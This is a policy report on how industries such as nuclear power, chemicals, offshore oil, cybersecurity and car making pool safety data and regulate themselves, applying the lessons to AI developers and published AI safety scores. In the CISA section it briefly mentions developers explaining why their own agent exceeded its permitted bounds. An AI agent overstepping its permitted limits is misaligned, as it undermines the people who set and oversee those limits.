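Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives and tough private reviews, and says federal authority and costly penalties contributed little. But an insurer and a regulator both back INPO's grades.

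The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers operators for damage at their own plants. Its staff may read INPO's grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. Sites with top grades pay lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have to tell the insurer promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No operator had left by 2011, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. Members of a mutual insurer share its losses, so each also has a financial reason to want the others to be careful.

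A utility that left INPO could lose its insurance, which discourages free-riding much more than the Keystone project's threat of exclusion.

INPO meets the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year to discuss trends, and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but remained dissatisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

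The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure was not enough for the worst operator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its management changed only after the regulator had closed it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that Rees reached a similar view. He called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and also thought it helped that INPO had few members and that price regulation limited competition between them.

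INPO is expensive, partly because it matches industry salaries so that its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some inspections were not rigorous enough, and has asked whether a body the industry funds can be impartial.

### Did the plants become safer?

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are too rare for this to prove much. Even if one happened every 15 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of going 46 years without one.

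Measures of everyday operation improved a great deal. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. The oil spill commission adds that plants had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. But starting from the year after the country's worst reactor accident overstates the improvement, because that year was not normal. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

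Market deregulation is a rival explanation for the later improvement. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a difference-in-differences design to measure the effect of the sales, and found that the reactors then became safer and generated more electricity. Hausman's article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, says only that safety may have improved. She argues that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, presumably because a shut-down reactor earns nothing. Place told Camacho that an emergency shutdown also costs about $10 million, even in a simple case.

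Hausman's result isn't evidence against INPO, because the reactors were part of INPO both before and after their sale, but it does mean that INPO wasn't the only cause of the improvement since the late 1990s. The sales came too late to explain the improvement in the 1980s, though stricter regulation after the accident could explain it.

The sales are also encouraging for AI, because INPO kept all its members when many of them became commercial rivals. But by then the members had worked together for nearly 20 years, whereas AI developers would start as rivals.

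INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. A former NRC official told him newcomers haven't seen the benefits of membership and tend to regard it as red tape. An adviser to one company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled its own rules for very small reactors. Place said INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

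The regulator behind INPO may be weakening as well. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) reports that developments over the past year have challenged the NRC's independence. The NRC also plans to reduce plant inspections, and its chair justifies such changes by citing the industry's own safety culture. If Rees is right that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, the NRC can't safely rely on INPO to make up for fewer inspections.

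### The chemical industry's "velvet glove"

A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian chemical companies responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the late 1980s. King and Lenox say the industry had a reputation problem. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% in the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

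Every company in the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

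Members of Responsible Care shared advice at thousands of meetings a year, but they did not pool incident data or compare audited results. The programme is therefore a test of joint work without outcome data, which makes it almost the opposite of a benchmark report.

Economists would expect that companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, and might then make less effort because outsiders were watching them less closely. King and Lenox tested this using emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents instead, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) examined what changed when outside auditors began checking members.

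| | King and Lenox | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is | Accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital | Work-related accidents |
| Data | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 1,460 plants, 1995–2010 |
| Comparison | Yearly improvement of members and non-members | Members' accident rate and an estimate of what it would have been outside the programme | Members and non-members, before and after outside certification |
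| Result | Members improved more slowly, or no differently | 69% fewer accidents, with weak statistical support | No significant effect of certification |

### Why emissions and accidents gave different answers

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions data that companies have to report to the US government, so they did not have to rely on what members told the association. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production, then tracked how the difference changed from year to year. Members had higher emissions than expected when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members.

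Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That test is more reliable because it removes lasting differences between companies, but it relies on the few that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make their starting levels look worse. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period, so members could have pointed to a large fall in their own emissions.

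Members of the programme also did worse than non-members in a simple comparison of accident rates. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, while non-members had 1.12. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join.

To separate the two effects, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that encouraged companies to join but did not affect accidents, so they used government rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut these pollutants anyway gave up little by making Responsible Care's pollution pledge, so it was more likely to join. They argue that equipment that cleans exhaust gases does nothing to prevent falls or explosions. They then estimated that members had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants in the programme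 and would have had 4.31 without it.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. The estimated rate without the programme, 4.31, is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. For that to be right, members' plants would have to be far more dangerous in ways the data do not record. The estimates also conflict, because the rate without the programme is 6.70 for accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of related safety rules, even though these are only some of the accidents counted in the 4.31. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents is not significant at all. The study offers some support for the view that the programme reduced accidents, but the 69% figure should not be taken literally.

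Both studies could still be right about the direction of the effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied emissions over the same years and also found no reduction among members, so the choice of period or researchers probably doesn't explain the contrast. Their explanation is that accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply by being more attentive, whereas cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals. This is plausible, although they offered it after seeing the results.

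If the same applies to AI, a joint programme without sanctions would mostly get developers to prevent failures that already lose them customers. Getting them to prevent failures that mainly hurt other people would take stronger pressure.

The programme may also have weakened members' reasons to police each other by reducing the harm they suffered from each other's accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to others grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body.

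### What outside certification changed

The early checks on members were weak. Li and colleagues recount that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, asked 192 member plants nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public, and about 19 plants answered them all. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information. The peer reviewers did not audit companies or identify breaches of regulations. INPO also uses peer reviewers, but it grades their findings and can pass them to a regulator.

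From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Li and colleagues compared members' accidents with those of similar non-members before and after this change, and found that certification had no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect. They also found no evidence that members, certified or not, had fewer accidents than non-members between 1995 and 2010. Perhaps only the first companies to join made the early gains, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

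Pollution seems to have responded better. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members reduced their pollution relative to non-members after certification began. This fits the earlier explanation, because an auditor adds more pressure where a company has little reason of its own to act. Auditors can find breaches, but someone still has to impose consequences. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business essay by King, lists outside checks among the features of more successful programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

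### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. BP was in charge of the well but relied heavily on two contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, which also made serious mistakes.

BP had reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its recent record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. But injury rates mostly count events such as slips and sprains, so they are a poor measure of explosion risk. After a blast at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, investigators criticised the company for confusing the two. They also found that BP had not acted on the lessons of three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. Better sharing between companies would not have fixed that, since BP already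 had the information.

Pooling incident data could have helped prevent blowouts. The oil spill commission lists 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which a company lost control of a well. No operator had more than about five, so each would have struggled to find a pattern in its own records.

The commission argued that oil companies, like the nuclear utilities, had reason to cooperate because one firm's disaster could threaten all of them. The oil under the seabed belongs to the public, which also gave the government unusually strong leverage. It could require companies to join a safety institute as a condition of access.

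The commission also saw why an oil version of INPO would be harder to build. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use only a few designs, while rigs move between very different wells and companies keep introducing new technology. Oil companies range from large multinationals to small independents. Executives feared that joint safety work could lead to antitrust claims, and the offshore regulator's director warned that companies might not want inspectors to see proprietary technology. The Oil & Gas Journal agreed that much of the nuclear model did not fit the oil industry, and added that there can be more than one right way to drill a well.

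Fragmentation may be the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, since Rees found that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. Trade secrets are harder to overcome. Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they have technology to hide from one another, like the oil companies.

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote safety standards and lobbied for the industry. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", rules that almost every company could already meet. API had also resisted a rule requiring companies to have safety management systems, and opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. A standards body for AI would face the same conflict of interest if the developers'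 lobbyists ran it.

API rejected the criticism and said it was developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. This led to the Center for Offshore Safety, which API set up in-house in 2011, against the commission's advice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011), a report cast doubt on how serious and sustained the industry's efforts would be, because industry research had shrunk over 20 years and focused much more on finding and producing oil than on safety.

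Companies cooperated more readily on responding to spills. Four of the largest committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep equipment ready to contain the next deepwater blowout, which didn't require anyone to disclose a failure. The commission still worried that the funding would stop, because after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 the industry had promised to pay for research on cleaning up oil and then lost interest.

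### A confidential pool run by statisticians

The closest equivalent to aviation's data pool is SafeOCS, a government programme that collects confidential reports of equipment failures, near misses and other warning signs from offshore operations. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, pays for it, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it independently under a law that protects the reports' confidentiality. A statistics agency is a sensible trusted third party because it doesn't compete with the companies or issue their permits.

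Most companies did not take part at first, despite confidentiality. The regulator's director said that participation had risen from 3% when he took over to 59%, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. In October 2016 SafeOCS also began receiving the equipment failure reports that federal well-control rules required. In the six months covered by its 2016 report, 14 of 20 active rig operators recorded 821 failures. It seems unlikely that all of the other six had nothing to report in half a year.

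SafeOCS also has a voluntary programme that covers a wider range of safety data. Its managers were still making the business case for it to oil companies in 2019, in Collia and Moreau's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*.

The pool has produced some useful engineering work. SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) describes a special report on valves that shut off a well below the seabed, which combined failure data with information from the manufacturers. Involving manufacturers makes sense because a drilling company can replace a faulty valve, but only the manufacturer can redesign it. Participation rates and reports like this one show that the system is active but are not evidence that blowouts have become less common.

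SafeOCS also lacks most of INPO's ways of putting pressure on companies. It does not inspect rigs or show chief executives how their companies compare, and a company can skip the voluntary programme without losing its insurance or leases. The commission's idea of making access to the seabed conditional on membership of a safety institute would have given companies a much stronger reason to take part.

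## Cybersecurity firms and car makers: pooling among direct commercial rivals

An offshore oil company loses nothing by skipping SafeOCS's voluntary programme. A company whose direct competitors would read its reports has even more reason to stay out. Suppose two rivals each have one incident to report. Reading the other's report is worth 5 to a firm, because it can fix the same weakness before anything goes wrong. A firm loses 2 by filing its own report, through staff time, embarrassment and help to a competitor. If both share, each gains 5 − 2 = 3.

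The table gives one firm's gain, first in a pool that both firms can read regardless, then in one that only contributors may read.

| The firm's choice | Open pool, rival shares | Open pool, rival withholds | Contributors only, rival shares | Contributors only, rival withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Withhold | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the open pool, each firm's payoff is 2 higher if it withholds, whatever its rival does, so both withhold and get nothing.

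Under a contributors-only rule like the airlines', a firm that withholds while its rival shares gets 0 instead of 5, so it does better by sharing. But if it expects its rival to withhold, it still does better by withholding, so a pool can fail to start even though every firm would gain from it. With these numbers, a firm should share only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to share.

A trusted third party can lower that threshold if most of the loss from sharing comes from a competitor reading the report. It can hold each report until the other arrives, so a firm whose rival backs out loses only the staff time. If staff time accounts for 0.5 of the loss of 2, a firm gains on average by sharing once its rival is more than about 14% likely to share.

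The contributors-only rule is also easy to cheat, because a firm can file a useless report with almost no effort and still read its rival's. The organisers therefore have to judge the value of what members submit, and they usually can't know what a member left out. Repeated dealings help a little, since a firm that cheats once and then gets nothing has a total of 5 after two years, compared with 6 for one that keeps sharing. But this deters cheating only if the others notice it, and an incident that a company keeps to itself may leave no trace outside the company.

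### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out what happens when firms also choose how much to spend on security. In their model, a firm's risk of a breach falls with its own spending and with whatever its partner shares. One of their examples uses this formula:

chance of a breach = 1 / [(1 + own spending) × (1 + shared part of partner's spending)]

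Suppose a breach would cost either firm 100. The formula then gives these results for each firm:

| | Spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 9.0 | 10.0% | 19.0 |
| Full sharing, each firm sets its own spending | 3.6 | 4.6% | 8.3 |
| Full sharing, spending set to minimise the joint cost | 4.8 | 2.9% | 7.8 |

In this case, sharing makes both firms safer even though each spends much less. Both would be better off if each spent somewhat more, but neither considers how its spending benefits the other.

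The gain in safety depends on the formula. Gordon and colleagues give another example in which sharing raises the chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm is still better off, since it saves more than it expects to lose. But the model counts only the firm's own losses. If an AI incident mostly hurts other people, a developer could join a pool, cut its safety budget and be better off while the public became less safe.

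These results all assume that somebody enforces the sharing. If firms can choose how much to share, the model's only equilibrium is that they share nothing, even though sharing has no direct cost. A partner that receives more information spends less on its own security, and so has less to give back. The model also leaves out cases in which a firm wins customers when its rival suffers a breach, which Gordon and colleagues say would be a further reason not to share.

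The proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the other's losses. In the numerical example, a firm would pay 100 whenever its partner suffered a breach and receive a fixed 2.9 in return. These payments cancel out on average if both firms behave as well as they should, and they give each firm a reason to protect the other. But the organiser would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's risk responds to spending, which would be difficult. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer is a rough real-world version of the scheme.

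Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* because their model includes customers. In it, two firms sell competing products, and each decides how much to share and invest before setting its price. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. Firms had reason to worry about leaks. In 2003 the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems, claiming that CERT had passed its information to third parties. A hacker also intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

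On the other hand, customers in the model trust firms more when they know the firms are cooperating on security. A firm that shares therefore increases demand for its rival's product. This helps the firm because the rival can raise its price, which eases the pressure on the firm to keep its own price low.

That effect is stronger when the two products are close substitutes, so the model predicts more sharing in more competitive industries. It also predicts more sharing by larger firms, which gain more from any improvement because they sell more. Firms in the model always share some information but never all of it, though this follows from Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions about the size of the leakage costs. If cooperation reduced demand instead of raising it, the firms would share nothing.

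The prediction about competition is encouraging for AI, since frontier developers sell fairly close substitutes. But it holds only if customers notice the cooperation and are willing to pay for it, which may not be true of buyers of AI models. Part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices, which a competition authority would count as a harm. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share even more when they join one after the other, and attribute this to tacit collusion.

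The two models' conclusions differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how sharing affects a firm's sales. Both models are theoretical, so neither can show which assumption is right for a given industry.

### Sharing centres and the 2015 Act

Since a presidential directive in 1998, the US government has encouraged industries to set up *information sharing and analysis centres* (ISACs). An ISAC collects reports of attacks and weaknesses from companies in one industry and sends its members a summary with advice on defences. Gal-Or and Ghose describe one that 19 leading technology companies announced in January 2001. Its members included Symantec and Computer Associates, which sold security products to other large companies.

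Gordon and colleagues complained in 2003 that the centres had ignored the free-riding problem. Companies could choose whether to join and what to report, and had no particular incentive to report fully.

Congress later tried to make sharing less risky. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not require companies to share, but it gives them several protections when they do. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, describe the main ones:

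- Companies that exchange cybersecurity information with one another are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so.
- The Act protects companies from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Members of the public can't obtain the shared material through freedom-of-information laws.
- A company that shares a document does not thereby give up legal privilege or trade-secret protection for it.
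- The Act overrides conflicting state law.

Companies and agencies must remove personal information not directly related to a threat before sharing data, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies.

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe how attackers work, such as how they get around a security control, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or stopping them. A company can often share an indicator without explaining what it did wrong. The Act is therefore a better model for AI developers warning one another about a new attack on their models than for developers explaining why their own agent exceeded its permitted bounds. A proposed AI bill nevertheless copies the Act's approach to antitrust.

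The protections have also been unreliable lately, because Congress gave the original law a ten-year limit and has not agreed on a long-term replacement.

| Date | What happened to the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | It lapsed at the start of a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapsed again for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed a retroactive renewal until 30 September |
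| September 2026 | Congress passed another short extension, until 11 December |

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that most opposition to a long renewal has come from one senator, Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee and wants changes to protect free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate's version stalled in July when a vote to begin debate failed. By mid-November the bill's prospects were uncertain because Republicans were about to lose control of both chambers and had little time left to pass it (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

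The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the first lapse appears to have had limited effect on sharing, though the article gives no figures. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections soon. Still, the surgical hospitals in Illinois also kept pooling data without the federal protection they had planned to use.

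New projects may depend on the Act more than established ones do. The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies find and patch software weaknesses as AI makes them easier to exploit. Industry associations told Congress that the project would be fundamentally at risk without the Act. They were lobbying for an extension at the time, but a company's lawyers would plausibly hesitate to approve a new arrangement whose legal protection might expire within weeks.

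### What the audits counted

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that passes cyber threat indicators and defensive measures between government and companies in real time. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, shows how much use of the system has varied.

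| Year | Indicators and measures shared | Participants (agencies, companies and others) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume of sharing is a poor measure of how many organisations share. In 2021 half the participants dropped out, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. The volume collapsed in 2022 mostly because one federal participant, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 mostly because one cybersecurity platform joined in March and passed on data from its own customers. That platform supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total for 2024 would probably have been a little over 2 million.

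Free-riding would explain why many participants read the data and few contribute, but other explanations are possible. A smaller company may see few attacks that a big security platform hasn't already recorded. The Record reports that auditors partly blamed the fall in participation on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. A company might reasonably leave a free service if it spends more time sorting the data than it saves by using them.

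The law's protections applied from 2020 through 2024, so they can't explain the decline. Removing legal risk evidently wasn't enough to keep companies in the system.

Some of this sharing may have moved to other channels. Federal agencies also share threat information through email, briefings and separate programmes for industries such as energy and banking. IC OIG found that sharing as a whole improved in 2023 and 2024. *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the Act had contributed positively to sharing. It adds that before the Act, organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information. That seems too strong, since ISACs had already existed for well over a decade.

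None of these findings shows that participants had fewer breaches. The Act asked the inspectors general to review matters such as privacy, timeliness and barriers to sharing, but not to compare breach rates. Participants who spoke to DHS OIG said the automated system helped protect them, but only ten of the 135 asked for their views replied. The agency that runs the system stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it judged that they cost more than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that the agency had no firm count of successes.

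Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the attackers in the United States, and shared what they had learned with 80 other countries. The case illustrates what sharing can achieve once an attack has been discovered, but we don't know how the response would have gone without the Act.

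A study comparing breach rates would face the same problems of uneven detection and self-selection as the hospital studies. A fairer measure might be how long known attackers stay inside a network before anyone finds them, or how many members are breached by the same attack after the first victim reports it.

The automated system is also a poor test of a collaborative, because its members pool traces of attacks without having to agree on any change. The chemical industry's programme was nearly the reverse, with meetings but no pooled data.

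### Car makers and matched crash records

Car makers compete for the same buyers and advertise safety to win them, yet several have pooled data successfully. In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, convened the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) with MITRE, the research contractor that runs the airlines' pool. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, members volunteer their data and an independent third party runs the partnership. That third party is MITRE, so car makers don't have to trust a rival or their regulator with their data.

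The partnership studies driver assistance systems. The best known is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. The partnership's stated purpose is to produce evidence of how well such systems work on real roads (PARTS, 2025).

Neither the police nor the car makers can easily answer that question alone. A police report may show that one car ran into another, but often not whether the first had automatic braking, which used to be optional on many models. The manufacturer knows what it fitted to each car but not which cars later crashed. An analyst who has both sets of records can match them using each vehicle's unique identification number.

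The analyst then has to allow for differences in how much people drive. One common method compares crashes the system should prevent with crashes it should not affect. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 200 times and are hit from behind 100 times, while the figures for cars with the system are 96 and 100. Being hit from behind depends mostly on time spent in traffic and on other drivers, so the two groups had about the same exposure. The ratio of the first type of crash to the second is 2 without the system and 0.96 with it, which suggests that the system prevented 52% of the crashes it was meant to prevent. The method is imperfect, since a car that brakes suddenly may be more likely to be hit from behind.

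The partnership's second study on the subject is very large. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) says it combined the manufacturers' equipment data with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It included more than twice as many vehicle models as the first study, from 2022. WardsAuto gives the main results:

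| Model years | Reduction in rear-end crashes with automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 46% |
| 2021–2023 | 52% |

For every 100 rear-end crashes among cars without the system, there were 54 among cars with the older version and 48 among cars with the newer one, or 11% fewer. Some of that improvement could come from a change in the comparison group. As the system became common, the cars without it may increasingly have been cheap models, whose drivers may differ from other drivers in ways that are hard to adjust for.

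The partnership has since extended its work to injury crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) lists contributors from nine car makers, including Ford, General Motors, Honda and Subaru. General Motors and NHTSA each provided one of the two chairs of the group that worked on the methods, so rivals helped to design the analysis as well as supplying the data.

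Sharing data was probably easier for car makers than sharing incident reports would be for AI developers, because the car makers' data are not very sensitive. A list of which cars had automatic braking reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn from a dealer. The accounts of failure come from the police, so no company has to report its own. In terms of the opening example, the loss from filing a report is much less than 2. A car maker that stays out also can't learn from the study how well its own systems work, because MITRE doesn't know which of its cars have them.

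A study could still embarrass a company whose system performs badly. The headline results group cars by model year rather than brand, which reduces that risk but makes the results less useful to buyers comparing brands.

AI developers could copy part of this design by telling a third party which safeguards they had switched on in each version of a model. The third party could match those records to reports of harm and check whether safeguards that score well on published benchmarks also prevent incidents in use. The PARTS study makes a similar check of whether braking systems that work on a test track also prevent crashes in traffic. The main obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of the police report. Outsiders rarely record AI incidents in a standard form, and often can't tell which version of a model was involved.

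### Whether the pool itself made cars safer

The PARTS results are strong evidence that automatic braking works, but they don't show that pooling data made cars safer, because the brakes work the same way whether or not the manufacturer belongs to the partnership.

The timing also limits how much credit the pool deserves. Cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years went on sale before the partnership had produced anything, and their systems already prevented almost half of rear-end crashes. The first effectiveness study appeared in 2022, when many cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years were already on the road and most of the others must have been close to production. Members may have seen some results earlier, but the partnership is unlikely to have caused much of the improvement from 46% to 52%. Jennifer Morrison, a Mazda safety manager who speaks for the partnership, told WardsAuto that the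 industry voluntarily developed and deployed these systems.

The pool could still save lives later. If it shows that a system works badly in some conditions, such as at night, engineers at several companies could fix the same weakness. Good evidence might also persuade a manufacturer to fit a system to every car, not just the expensive versions.

To show that pooling had made members' cars safer, researchers would need to identify a change that members made because of a pooled result, then check whether crashes fell faster in their new models than in those of manufacturers outside the partnership. Since outsiders can copy published findings, the test would work best on something members learned before the study came out.

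## Published safety scores for AI models

An outsider can usually score an AI model without the developer's agreement, whereas the car makers' partnership can study only the companies that agree to supply data. Rivals never have to meet, trust one another or reveal how they work. Buyers can compare products, and regulators can use the results. A new company faces the same test as an established one and doesn't need its competitors to admit it to a group. Anyone who doubts a score can look up how the testers arrived at it.

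Published scores can also cover companies that might never join an incident-data pool. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, although none of them had answered its survey. Companies can still keep their systems out of some published results. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, left systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA out of its French results because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit them.

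### Three scores and what they measure

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests models. Two other indexes grade companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes one, and university researchers publish the other, the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

| | AILuminate | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's replies to hazardous prompts | A company's safety practices | What a company discloses |
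| Evidence | 12,000 private prompts per language | Public documents and a company survey | Company reports and public documents |
| Judges | Other AI models | Seven experts | The researchers, using 100 indicators |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified legal advice. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts but keeps the official ones private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. It also means outsiders can check the method but can't rerun the official test.

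Most AILuminate grades are based on how a model compares with a reference, which is a composite of the two small open models that do best on the test. A model earns "Good" if it breaks the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference, and "Very Good" if it does so less than half as often. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 240 of 12,000 replies. A model that does so in 200 is "Good". If a later reference does so in only 120, the same model drops to "Fair" without having changed. These grades are therefore better for comparing models than for tracking progress. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

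The named English results cover 15 systems from 2024, all long since superseded. Four were graded "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Mistral Large rose from "Fair" to "Good" with a filter on its output, so a grade depends on the set-up as well as the model.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for safety in ordinary use, but that every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack. Buyers can't yet use the AILuminate benchmark to compare how safe models are under attack, because MLCommons describes its attack test as a draft, focuses it on open-weight models and doesn't name the models it tested.

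The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks its experts to grade companies in six areas. The grades are based on 37 indicators, including whether outsiders test models before release and whether staff can safely report concerns. The experts decide how much weight to give each one. Two indicators measure cooperation or agreement more than safety: whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

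| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average score in 2026 (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
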